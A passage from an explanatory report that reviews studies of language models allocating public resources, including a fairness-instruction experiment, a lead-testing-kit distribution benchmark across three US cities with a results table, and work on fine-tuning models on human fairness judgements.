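One obvious remedy is to tell the model to be fair. In the town experiment, Shi and colleagues told ten models in one version of the instructions that the mayor must be fair or risk dismissal, and in another that fairness would strengthen the mayor's position. Each version raised the fairness score by 0.08 on average and lowered the return by six or seven points. Softer appeals to justice or shared values raised the fairness score by only 0.02 to 0.03. Both stronger versions also included the words "You must be fair", so the gain may come from that order rather than from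 the threat or reward.

The models' responses varied widely. The threat raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness score from 0.48 to 0.70, while DeepSeek-V3.1's score fell slightly. Even with these instructions, no model distributed the work as evenly as random assignment.

*Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?* (Afane, Wang and Chen, 2025) came closer to testing an equal-need rule. The researchers asked models to distribute 1,000 lead-testing kits for children in each of Chicago, New York and Washington. The instructions listed the criteria: the number of untested children, past lead exposure, the rate of high results per 1,000 tests, and the share of residents with public health insurance. The models could search for data. The researchers then counted how many of each city's three highest-priority areas appeared in a model's top three.

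| Model and mode | Priority areas found, out of nine |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5, deep research | 6 |
| ChatGPT 5, agent mode | 5 |
| Claude 4.5, extended thinking | 5 |
| Claude 4.5, deep research | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, deep research | 2 |

All five models left West Englewood, one of Chicago's worst-affected neighbourhoods, out of their top three. In Washington, two models also left out ZIP code 20011, where the rate of high results was nearly twice that of any other area. Gemini gave half the city's kits to two areas with rates below the city average, one of which, 20019, also features in the lawsuit against Amazon. Afane and colleagues found that models used outdated figures and relied on articles that called a neighbourhood vulnerable without giving data. Longer searches didn't reliably help.

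They also report that several models favoured densely populated ZIP codes over those with more lead exposure. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they specified the number of untested children, while the score behind the researchers' ranking uses the percentage. An area with 20,000 children, 40% of them untested, has twice as many untested children as one with 5,000 children, 80% of them untested, but ranks lower by percentage. The score also gives lead exposure a fixed weight of one half, which was not in the instructions. Some of the apparent errors could therefore be reasonable interpretations of an incomplete rule, though missing ZIP code 20011 is hard to excuse under any interpretation.

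Telling a model to allocate by need might not remove the penalty Lukk found for people blamed for their own hardship, because the model could treat them as less needy. Lukk kept the basic instructions the same throughout, so the study doesn't test this. An agency that wants equal help for equal need could explicitly tell the model not to count the cause of the hardship, then test whether the allocations change.

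Further training on human judgements has not solved the problem either. Han and colleagues trained two models on the answers from the pirate study. One improved on some questions, but mainly by giving the most common human answer whether or not the share was fair. The other became much less accurate on the swapping questions. The researchers think the available data are too limited for this kind of training.

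An agency that can state its rule precisely often doesn't need a language model to apply it. The priority score for lead tests is a weighted sum of three figures that a spreadsheet can calculate, and in the town experiment two one-line rules outscored all 20 models. A language model may still be useful for extracting facts from letters and case notes, if a person can check those facts before a formula uses them. For humanitarian aid, *AllotNet* (2026) instead proposes a small choice model whose workings people can read, on the grounds that setting priorities by hand is no longer practical at today's budgets. Its developers tested the model on a synthetic population whose answers they had fixed in advance, so it is still unknown whether it can capture the judgements of real aid workers.
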